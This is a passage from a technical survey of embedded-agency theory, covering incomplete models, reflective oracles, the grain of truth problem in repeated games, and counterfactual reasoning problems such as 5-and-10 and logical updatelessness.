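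Kosoy proved that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts, with probability 1, get arbitrarily close to every model in the collection that contains the true distribution. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution from within a model and chooses each observation after seeing the forecast.

The proof uses gamblers, which correspond to the traders in a logical inductor. If a forecast lies outside a convex set, some bet has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. For example, if the forecaster gives the report 2 a probability of 4%, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a share that is worth at least 10 cents on average. This makes a profit in the long run whichever distribution in the set is the true one. Unlike the bet on copied bits, this one often loses, so Kosoy's gambler bets only when the expected profit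 is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk and its earlier bets are nearly settled. Since no gambler with bounded losses can win without limit, the forecasts must move into the set.

The gamblers' weights fall more slowly down the list than in the 2016 algorithm. Kosoy gives gambler k a weight of 1/(k+1)² and divides it among budgets b in proportion to 1/b³. For gambler number 100, if it never risks as much as $1, these weights lower the limit on its winnings from about 10^31 dollars to about $23,000. A smaller limit means fewer bad forecasts. However, the limit still grows exponentially with the length of the program, because in a list ordered by length, a program of ℓ bits may be near position 2^ℓ.

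Kosoy's theorem covers forecasts over any fixed horizon. For the copied bits, the forecast probability that the pair ten or a thousand places ahead will match approaches 1. But the theorem does not guarantee that the forecaster will become confident that every future pair will match. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true distribution does get reliable forecasts over unlimited periods. Kosoy also sets aside how much computing a forecaster needs, which is a serious omission for a small agent.

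### A mixture whose hypotheses can consult it

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, showed that a Bayesian mixture can learn partial patterns without the market used in the work on incomplete models, if its hypotheses can use the mixture's own predictions. The hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. The mixture is also one of these programs, so the hypotheses can ask the oracle about its predictions.

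One hypothesis gives each copied bit probability 1 and uses the mixture's own probability for every other bit. It is easy to describe because it needs only the copying rule and an instruction to use the mixture's probabilities elsewhere. If its weight is 2^−20, the mixture's total loss exceeds its own by at most 20 bits. The two make identical predictions on the first bit of each pair, so the whole difference comes from the copied bits, where the hypothesis has zero loss. The mixture's total loss on the copied bits is therefore at most 20 bits. It can give a copied bit a probability of 50% at most 20 times, or 99% at most about 1,380 times, however complex the rest of the stream is.

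This guarantee is stronger than any that holds for Solomonoff's mixture. It limits the sum of the errors, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed can be infinite for the normalised mixture. The argument for the limit fails for the mixture because it requires hypotheses that use the mixture's own predictions, which no program can compute.

Kusum extends the method to rules that give a range for the probability of the next bit. The comparison hypothesis then moves the mixture's forecast to the nearest value in the range. Let d be the distance between the forecast and the range at each step, and let K be the length in bits of a program that computes the range. If the true distribution obeys the rule, then

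2 × the expected sum of all the d² ≤ (K + C)·ln 2,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 20, the forecast is expected to miss the range by more than ten percentage points at most 693 times. A range can also be a single value, such as a 90% chance that the label is correct. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised mixture can learn random rules of this kind. Kusum answers the question for the reflective mixture but leaves it open for the ordinary one. Kosoy's theorem covers a wider variety of models but gives no such bound.

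Kusum also proves that the reflective mixture is well calibrated on every stream if it makes forecasts in the relevant range often enough. The reasoner with two hypotheses about a fair coin is not well calibrated because neither hypothesis corrects its own forecasts. The reflective mixture includes hypotheses that do, such as "whatever the mixture predicts, but closer to 1/2 when it predicts 2/3". If such a correction kept improving the forecasts, its hypothesis would beat the mixture by an unlimited amount, which is impossible.

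Markets and reflective mixtures therefore both succeed because they let a small correction to the combined forecast compete on its own merits. Reflective mixtures, however, require a reflective oracle, which no program can replace, and the hypotheses that consult it have unlimited computing time. A market is the better starting point for an agent smaller than its environment, because a program can set the market's prices, although very slowly.

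### From forecasts to decisions

An agent also has to act when its model doesn't predict part of the environment. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for such cases. An infra-Bayesian agent uses incomplete models as its hypotheses. It values each plan at the lowest expected utility the plan has under any distribution the model allows, and chooses the plan with the highest value.

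Suppose the agent can either take 60 cents or guess a bit from the copied stream and win $1 if it is right. If the bit is the second of a pair, the agent can be sure of winning the dollar. If the bit is the first, any fixed guess might be wrong, and guessing by coin toss wins 50 cents on average, so the agent takes the 60 cents.

Deciding by the worst case makes learning harder. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Plan A pays $1 if a ball drawn at random is red or yellow, and plan B pays $1 if it is black or yellow. In the worst case, A has a 1/3 chance of winning, while B always has a 2/3 chance, so the agent chooses B. Someone then draws the ball and announces that it is not yellow. If the agent discards the yellow cases and recalculates, A has at least a 1/3 chance, while B's chance could be zero because the urn may contain no black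 balls. The agent would switch to A, against its original choice, even though both plans pay the same for a yellow ball.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping a record of what each plan would have earned in the cases that did not happen. After the announcement, it still values A at 1/3 of a dollar and B at 2/3, so it stays with B. The drawback is that its choices depend on possibilities it knows to be false.

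Planning for the worst case also makes the agent cautious. It treats everything its model leaves open as if an opponent controlled it, so it may turn down a good bet on something that is merely complicated. In return, it gets a guarantee that does not depend on the parts of the environment it cannot model.

### Objects, goals and the agent itself

Partial models solve one problem of embedded agents, but MIRI lists several others, including how to use models at different levels of detail. People reason about tables and chairs rather than particles, and they switch to a more detailed model when they need to. Contradictions between the models may be harmless, since a simple model is only an approximation, or they may be a sign that one of the models is seriously wrong. Standard probability theory offers little help in telling these cases apart.

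A market has some advantages here, but it can hide the partial models its traders use. The rule "a cup stays where someone puts it" is a good partial model because it leaves out the atoms. If the observations are pixels, though, a trader that uses this rule must recognise cups inside its own program, and the market receives only its orders. The market has no price for a sentence about cups unless its language has a word for them and something connects that word to pixels. A designer who inspected the prices might see excellent predictions of the next image but nothing to show how the system represents a cup. This falls short of MIRI's hope for a model made of parts that people can understand.

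The problem becomes more serious when a goal refers to an object that a better model leaves out. MIRI calls this an *ontological crisis*. People cope with it fairly well because the things they value belong to their everyday models. Someone who learns that a friend is made of atoms still cares about the friend. An inductor can learn to predict better with the new model, but no theorem about inductors shows how to restate an old goal in the new terms.

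The agent must also find itself in its model. AIXI's model of the environment has a place set aside for the agent, whereas a physical theory describes everything from the outside. One proposal is to add a *bridging hypothesis*, which connects what the agent knows by introspection to some part of the physical description. MIRI doubts this is the right structure and remarks that it doesn't resemble the way babies learn. A logical inductor can refer to its own prices because arithmetic can describe its program, but that description doesn't specify which machine is running the program. If two identical robots in a building run the same inductor and have seen the same images so far, neither can work out which of the two it is, even with a complete map of the building.

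## An environment that contains reasoners of equal size

A robot that shares a building with an identical robot has to predict what the other will do, and the other may be trying to predict it too. Each then needs a model of a reasoner as large as itself.

A small example is the game of *matching pennies*, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and that each has the other's full text. If both could predict perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent. Suppose player 1 chooses heads. Player 2 predicts this and chooses tails, so player 1, predicting that, chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that player 1 chooses tails leads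 to the same kind of contradiction.

In practice, the programs would never make a choice. Player 1's program starts by running player 2's to see what it does, but player 2's starts by running player 1's, so the simulations never end. The economist Ken Binmore concluded that a machine can perfectly predict the players in a game only if it is not one of them.

Suppose instead that each player has a list of hypotheses about its opponent and predicts by running all of them to the end. Such a player takes more steps than any program on its list. If each player were on the other's list, each would take more steps than the other, which is impossible. So at most one player can have the other on its list, and if they are built alike, neither does. Predicting without simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because for any program that predicts bits, someone can write a slightly longer program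 that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction.

AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out AIXI for a similar reason, since choosing the best action is harder than computing any environment in the class. More computing power doesn't remove the problem. Suppose every program can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports which ordinary programs stop. A player can then predict any ordinary program, but its opponent can consult the device too, and the device can't answer questions about programs that consult it. Kusum notes that the same problem recurs with every deterministic oracle. The best predictor for the programs that use an oracle is not one of those programs. A program with a stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but the stronger oracle also allows new programs, and no program using it can compute the best predictor for those.

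### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other if each player acts optimally given its beliefs and assigns positive probability to what the others actually do. The second condition is called a grain of truth. Under these conditions, play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

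Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

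Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, puts the best response outside the class. After both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once to see whether the opponent will return to cooperation, but neither tit-for-tat nor any of the original strategies does this.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a device called a *reflective oracle*. Programs may toss coins and ask the oracle questions. Each question names a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

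- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes;
- if it is below p, the oracle answers no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The third rule covers programs designed to contradict the oracle. Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always return yes, and M would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always return no, and M would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, with the oracle returning yes half the time. If M used a threshold of 30% instead, the oracle would return yes 70% of the time, and M would output 1 the other 30%.

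The oracle needs an extra rule for programs that sometimes run forever. Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.2 and 0.5. A program can find that number by repeatedly halving the range, and ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth. The oracle thus divides the missing probability between 0 and 1 so that their probabilities always add up to 1, whereas in Solomonoff's mixture, which is a semimeasure, they can add up to less.

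### Matching pennies with an oracle

Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses heads, and y the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 wins with probability y if it chooses heads and 1 − y if it chooses tails. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(payoff from heads − payoff from tails + 1)/2 = (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.

The program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when heads is the better choice for Player 1. Player 1 asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 does the same with its own payoffs, for which the formula gives 1 − x. Each player asks only one question and then moves, so there is no endless chain of simulations.

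If y were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, player 1 would always choose tails, so player 2 would always choose heads and y would be 1, also a contradiction. So y is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that x is 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Both players are indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers decide what they do.

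Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game arises from some reflective oracle. The oracle can therefore determine which equilibrium is played when the players' reasoning does not. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each earns a dollar if both keep to the same side. They could both keep left, both keep right, or each toss a coin. All three are equilibria, and neither driver's program selects among them.

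The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of the theorem that guarantees workable prices for a logical inductor. In both cases, a sudden jump at the threshold could leave no fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with prices. A reflective oracle's answers do jump from no to yes, but a fixed point still exists because the chance of a yes exactly at the threshold can be anything from 0 to 1. A paradoxical sentence about its own price is definitely true or false, though quick traders can't tell which, whereas the program that contradicts the oracle has a truly random output that no amount of computing would predict.

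### A class that contains its own best players

With a reflective oracle, a Bayesian mixture over all programs that use the oracle can itself be one of those programs. This is the mixture that learns partial patterns without a market. Choosing the best action against it takes one more oracle query, as in matching pennies, or a few more if there are more than two actions. Leike and colleagues used these two facts to construct a class containing every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for beliefs about the class. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses.

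No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approach one in the limit. At stage k, the program proposes answers to the first k questions, as probabilities in multiples of 2^−k. It checks them by running the programs concerned for k steps, using the proposed answers whenever those programs consult the oracle. If the answers are consistent, it moves on to stage k + 1, and if no proposal works, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the program eventually settles on a sequence that converges, but it cannot detect when it has made its last change. The oracle's answers are like a logical inductor's final prices in this respect, whereas a program can compute each of the inductor's daily prices exactly.

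Players who don't know the rules of a game can fail to learn the best strategy even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 wins a round if both players make the same choice, and player 2 wins otherwise. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three but could win them all by always playing heads. Player 2 could also win them all, by playing tails, tails, heads. This can happen even when both players are Bayesians who give the truth some probability, if each starts out nearly certain that breaking its routine would mean earning nothing ever again. Because the routine earns something, neither player experiments or discovers the mistake.

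*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by making players explore. Each player occasionally picks an environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and for a while does what would be best in that environment. If all the players do this, then for any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that each is within ε of its best response approaches 1. The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that hasn't come up in play.

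The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* calls this significant progress because it shows that the problem is solvable. It also notes that Thompson sampling loses a great deal of reward before play converges. This loss is serious if a single mistake can do permanent damage, because the theorem compares a player only with the best it can still do after that damage.

### What the later proof added

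In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original question about players who know the game but not each other's strategies. They say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution, and they supply one. Each player starts with a mixture over every strategy that a program with the oracle can follow, and always acts optimally given its beliefs. In a repeated game, play comes close to an equilibrium without any added exploration. The 2016 paper had also said that the players must know that they are all Bayesians, but this turns out to be unnecessary.

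Several theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar showed that a few reasonable conditions on a class of strategies contradict one another. One condition is that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that only makes moves the random strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, on round t, uses the oracle to predict the tth program's move and then makes the opposite one. Every deterministic program is the tth program for some t, so on that round it makes a move that this strategy never makes in the same situation.

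Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. If someone shifts the payoffs in matching pennies by small random amounts, a player almost never values the two choices exactly equally. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and its opponent can exploit its predictable moves. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary real-valued shifts, and that the oracle can adjust the probabilities of non-halting programs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but the result depends heavily on exact ties, which the oracle has to arrange.

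The theorems also require every player to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. If one driver's oracle selects the equilibrium where both keep left and the other's selects the one where both keep right, each driver acts optimally by their own calculation, but they crash. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

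### Agents that predict their own actions

An embedded agent can also be uncertain about its own future actions. An agent called Self-AIXI predicts these with one mixture of hypotheses and the environment with another, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward given both predictions. Because it predicts its later actions, it doesn't need to plan them. The original analysis assumed that the agent's hypotheses about itself included its actual strategy, but did not construct a class of hypotheses for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. They leave open whether a further technical condition holds, which is needed to prove that such an agent comes to act optimally.

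Wyeth and Hutter call one version of AIXI *joint AIXI*. It uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict actions and observations as one sequence, and it needs no oracle. For some sequences of actions, the mixture fails to learn that the reward copies the action, just as it can fail to learn a stream of copied bits. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, so nobody knows whether it would fail when choosing its own. Rescaling the probabilities solves the problem for deterministic environments, but it is an open question whether it does so for environments that involve chance.

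Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it presses a button with probability 90% and earns a dollar whether it presses or not. Under the second, it presses with probability 10% and earns nothing either way. If it imagines pressing, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%, so pressing looks worth 90 cents and not pressing looks worth 10. Pressing doesn't affect the payoff, so an agent that counted only the effects of its actions would value both choices at 50 cents.

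In *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by what it indicates, while in *causal decision theory* it judges an action only by its effects. Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture that weights hypotheses only by how well they predicted observations, given the actions. On any sequence of actions, its total loss exceeds that of AIXI's usual mixture by at most a fixed number of bits, a guarantee that joint AIXI lacks. They still favour AIXI with a reflective oracle, mainly because a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit, and therefore the agent too. They think the agent's main weakness is that it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would handle improving itself.

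*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines an agent's predictions about itself and everything else, and uses a reflective oracle to ensure that the truth is among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so it can link the agent's choices to those of similar agents. Favouring simple descriptions favours such links, because a description of a universe with two copies of an agent needs the agent's program only once, plus a few bits to specify the second copy. The hypothesis that another agent is a copy therefore starts with a fair amount of weight, however complicated the agent is.

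An agent's belief about whether another agent will make the same choice can change how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability c expects 3c dollars from cooperating and c + 4(1 − c) from defecting, so cooperating is better when c is above 2/3. An agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy can treat c as 1 and cooperate, while an agent that considers only the effects of its own choice defects whatever it expects the other to do.

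The paper proves that its agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to other agents' choices. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, two agents that always defect may each keep believing that the other would defect even if they themselves cooperated. The paper also defines an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but it proves convergence only to the subjective kind.

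### Two ways to deal with an equal

Reflective oracles restore realizability by enlarging the class of programs to include the reasoner and its opponents. Logical induction does not require realizability, because a trader can profit from one reliable relationship without modeling the whole environment.

| | Reflective oracle | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Unlimited time and an oracle that no program can replace | A finite but enormous calculation each day |
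| What the reasoner competes with | Every program that uses the oracle | Every polynomial-time trader |
| Is the truth among the hypotheses? | Yes, if all the reasoners share the oracle | Not required |
| Guarantee for prediction | Total loss within a fixed number of bits of any hypothesis | No trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk |
| Guarantee for action | Near-equilibrium play under certain conditions | None |

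A logical inductor can also reason about a reasoner of equal size. Suppose both players in matching pennies consult the same inductor on day n. Let H₁ be "player 1 plays heads on day n" and H₂ be "player 2 plays heads on day n". Player 1 plays heads if H₂ costs more than 50 cents, and player 2 plays heads if H₁ costs less than 50 cents. Both programs finish, because the inductor sets its prices without running either player's program to the end. If H₂ cost 60 cents on some late day, player 1 would play heads. The inductor's estimates of its own prices are accurate to within a small margin, so H₁ would cost nearly $1. Player 2 would then play tails, so H₂ would cost almost nothing, contradicting the assumed price of 60 cents. Similar arguments rule out every other price that is not close to 50 cents, so both prices approach 50 cents, matching the oracle's equilibrium.

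The moves are still deterministic, since they depend on which side of 50 cents the exact prices fall. Suppose player 2 now has a much larger inductor, one that traders can't exploit even with enough time to run player 1's inductor. It learns to predict player 1's moves, and player 2 wins nearly every round by doing the opposite. In player 1's market, H₂ is then true exactly when it costs 50 cents or less, so its price approaches 50 cents. Player 1's forecasts are as good as any quick method could make them, but player 1 almost always loses, even though it could win half the time by tossing a coin. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions, and player 1 would need more than good forecasts to choose the coin toss.

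### Degrees of belief about another program

An agent can sometimes predict another program by proof. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will. Levine describes what happens when two copies of FairBot play each other with no limit on their search for a proof. Each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, and they cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from endorsing its successor's proofs. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". Peano arithmetic can verify from the two programs that if a proof of φ exists, both copies will find the proof they need and cooperate. It therefore proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

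Another method is to simulate the opponent but occasionally act without simulating. If each program skips the simulation 5% of the time, a chain of nested simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. Like the reflective oracle, this method uses randomness to avoid an endless regress, but ordinary programs can run it.

Both methods give a definite verdict. Levine suggests logical induction for an agent that needs a degree of confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has a proof. The agent would look up the price of "the other program cooperates" and act on it. If the other program's behaviour doesn't depend on that price, this is an ordinary forecasting problem.

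The price of a sentence about two agents can be self-fulfilling if both agents act on it. Suppose two identical agents share an inductor, and each cooperates if "we both cooperate today" is priced above 80 cents. If the price is near $1, both cooperate and the sentence is true, while if it is near zero, both defect and the sentence is false. Either price is accurate, so no trader can profit by correcting it, and the logical induction criterion does not appear to favour either. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but two agents that rely on prices could defect forever even though their beliefs are accurate.

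## Choosing between five dollars and ten

An agent can also make bad choices from accurate prices when no other agent is involved. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the ten. The choice becomes difficult when the agent knows its own program and treats its choice as one more fact about the environment. To compare the bills, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one, although it will take only one. A claim about what would happen if the agent did something it will not do is a *counterfactual* about its own action.

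The wiki entry *5-and-10* informally describes how the reasoning can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so on this supposition $5 must be more than $10. It concludes that it should take the $5.

### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant turn this into an exact argument about two short programs. The environment's program pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent's program spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

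"if the agent takes the five, it gets x dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets y dollars",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

One would expect the search to fail. But let S be the sentence in which x is 5 and y is 0.

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent has time to find. Then the agent takes the five and gets $5, as S claims.
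2. The agent does not take the ten. In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if it takes the ten, it gets $0" is also true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory can establish this from the two programs, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10, because of the same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate. S is true and its proof is valid, so the agent can't discover an error by thinking longer. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*.

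This agent is slightly biased toward the five, because it takes the five whenever it finds a suitable proof. A less biased agent could search through proofs about what both choices pay, from shortest to longest, and act on the first one it finds. It would take the ten here, because the environment's program is simple. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. If the environment ran a convoluted program that did the same thing, the shortest proof might be spurious.

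A real agent is never certain that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can apply the same argument to the cases where it does. Uncertainty can also make the counterfactuals strange. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. It may go left for this reason alone, without having learned anything about the right-hand path.

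### Prices for an action the agent never takes

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, replaced proofs with a logical inductor. Let the payoff U be 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. On day n, the agent compares the market's expectation of U given that it takes the five with the expectation given that it takes the ten. It takes the five if the first is higher and the ten otherwise. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up taking the five every day.

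To calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the ten, the agent takes the part of its overall expected payoff that comes from cases in which it takes the ten, and divides that by the probability that it takes the ten. If that probability is zero, the result is 0/0. If it is small, the result can be badly wrong even when the prices are nearly right. In the table, the market's prices allow for a payoff of either $10 or nothing if the agent takes the ten.

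| Price of "takes the ten" | Price of "takes the ten and gets $10" | Gap | Expected payoff given the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1 cent | 9 cents | 0.1 |
| 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.1 |
| 0.01 cents | 0.001 cents | 0.009 cents | 0.1 |

The two sentences always have the same truth value, so a logical inductor must shrink the gap between their prices to zero. The gap does shrink here, but the expected payoff given the ten stays at 0.1, the equivalent of $1. This is less than the 0.5 for the five, so the agent takes the five. A trader that places larger orders to profit from the tiny gap also risks larger losses, because until the deductive process connects the two sentences, some plausible truth assignment has the agent taking the ten and getting nothing.

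Garrabrant's construction gives most of the market's starting wealth to one trader, which bets that taking the ten pays nothing. The trader uses conditional contracts, which traders can build from ordinary shares. A contract on the ten pays U dollars if the agent takes the ten and refunds the buyer if the agent takes the five.

Suppose that a pessimist with $11 thinks the contract is worthless, and a realist with $9 correctly values it at $1. As in the earlier market with two traders, each orders an amount equal to its wealth times the gap between its valuation and the price p. The orders cancel when

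11(0 − p) + 9(1 − p) = 0,

which gives a price of 45 cents. Both traders value the contract on the five at 50 cents. The agent therefore takes the five, all contracts on the ten are void, and both traders get their money back. The next day they have $11 and $9 again, and the same thing happens.

If the realist starts with $11 and the pessimist with $9, the price is 55 cents and the agent takes the ten. The realist gains $2.23, the price rises to 66 cents the next day, and the agent keeps taking the ten. A $2 difference in starting wealth determines what the agent does forever.

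In the 2016 algorithm, a trader's weight depends on its place in the list, so the order of the traders can cause the same failure. If these were the only two traders, and they traded by the same formula, a pessimist one place ahead of the realist would have twice its weight. The contract would cost 33 cents and the agent would take the five. If the traders swapped places, the contract would cost 67 cents and the agent would take the ten. The full list contains many other traders, and their combined effect is harder to work out. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat explained that researchers often study worst cases, such as one very rich trader, because the market's behaviour is hard to analyse. Eisenstat expected such cases to reflect real problems, but called the question difficult.

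Eisenstat also noted a remedy for this particular failure. If the market's prices must be consistent with everything already proved, and the process has proved that the ten pays $10, then the two sentences in the table must have equal prices and the conditional expectation is correct. The remedy doesn't help when the agent cannot prove in time what an action pays and has to learn from experience, because it gets no experience of actions it never takes.

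Prediction markets run by people have the same weakness. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) notes that researchers call it the "futarchy hack", after futarchy, a proposal to make policy decisions by prediction market. A rich opponent of a policy can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. The government then doesn't adopt the policy, and the opponent gets the money back.

### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considers an agent that sometimes takes an action it thinks is worse. It first checks the prices of "I take the five" and "I take the ten". If either is below some small ε, it takes that bill. Otherwise it compares the conditional expectations as before. Let ε be 1%. "I take the ten" is then a paradoxical sentence, since a price below 1 cent would make it true. Its price settles near 1 cent, and the agent takes the ten on about one day in a hundred. (Agents that rely on proofs have a similar "chicken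 rule", under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it.)

Exploration settles the pessimist's bets. Suppose the pessimist now has $1,000 and the realist $10, so a contract on the ten costs about 1 cent. The first time the agent explores the ten, the realist's wealth nearly doubles, to $19.80. After seven days of exploring the ten, the price is about 52 cents. The agent then prefers the ten and takes the five only when it explores. If the agent explores the ten on 1% of days, the switch takes about 700 days.

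The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat the days when it doesn't explore as a separate case and learn nothing about them from the days when it does.

Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous. An agent that explores 1% of the time has only about one chance in 23,000 of making 1,000 decisions without exploring. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that taking an action to explore can have different effects from choosing it in the ordinary way.

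Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the five. The market cannot predict on which days the agent will explore, so that probability doesn't depend on whether the agent explores that day.

| Agent's habit | Payoff on a normal day | Payoff on an exploration day |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five 99% of the time | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
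| Takes the ten 99% of the time | $10 + $1 = $11 | $5 + $1 = $6 |

The agent finds that the ten pays $5 more whatever its habit, so it learns to take the ten and earns $11 on a normal day instead of $104. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who tries to imitate it, the agent learns to defect. Its exploratory defections are profitable because the opponent doesn't foresee them. Once defection becomes a habit, the opponent predicts it and defects too.

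Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. If the applicant steals only when it explores, which is rare, the theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or treats it as an anomaly. An applicant who learns from this that stealing pays will not get the job.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* recommends *early exploration*, in which an early stage of the inductor determines when to explore. A predictor with enough time to run that stage can predict the exploration and respond to it as it would to an ordinary choice. The method does not help with a predictor too weak to run that stage.

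### A policy chosen before the facts came in

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if a predictor can predict every exploration. Each day, the agent learns a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes the five or the ten. If b is 1, a powerful predictor that does not know b estimates the probability that the agent would have taken the five if b had been 0, and the agent also gets $100 times that probability. If the predictor is right about the agent's policy, the payoffs are as follows.

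| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the five | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the five if b = 0, the ten if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The last policy is best, but an agent that decides after seeing b won't follow it. If b is 0, no bonus is available, so the agent takes the ten. If b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0, so it also takes the ten. It earns $10 a day. Before learning b, it would have committed to a different policy, so it has a reason to rewrite its own decision rule.

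Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. A person without a secret may refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Similarly, poker players play some strong hands the same way they play some weak ones.

An updateless agent would follow the best policy here. An ordinary Bayesian can be updateless because its original probabilities cover every observation it might make. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self may not know enough to choose a policy for all of them.

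The difficulty is greater when b is a logical fact, such as the parity of a digit of π. Suppose an inductor's prices settle the digit on day 1,000. A policy chosen using those prices gives no weight to the other case. Prices from day 1 can be almost anything. Prices from day 500 might be good enough and still leave the digit open, but they lack everything learned in the next 500 days, including facts the agent needs for other decisions. Different facts also become known on different days, so no single day suits every decision. The inductor's later prices combine the results of longer calculation with new evidence, and Garrabrant knows of no way to undo the effect of one logical fact while keeping the rest. Acting on a policy chosen before learning a logical fact is called *logical updatelessness*, and how to achieve it remains an open problem.

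### Hypotheses that make promises
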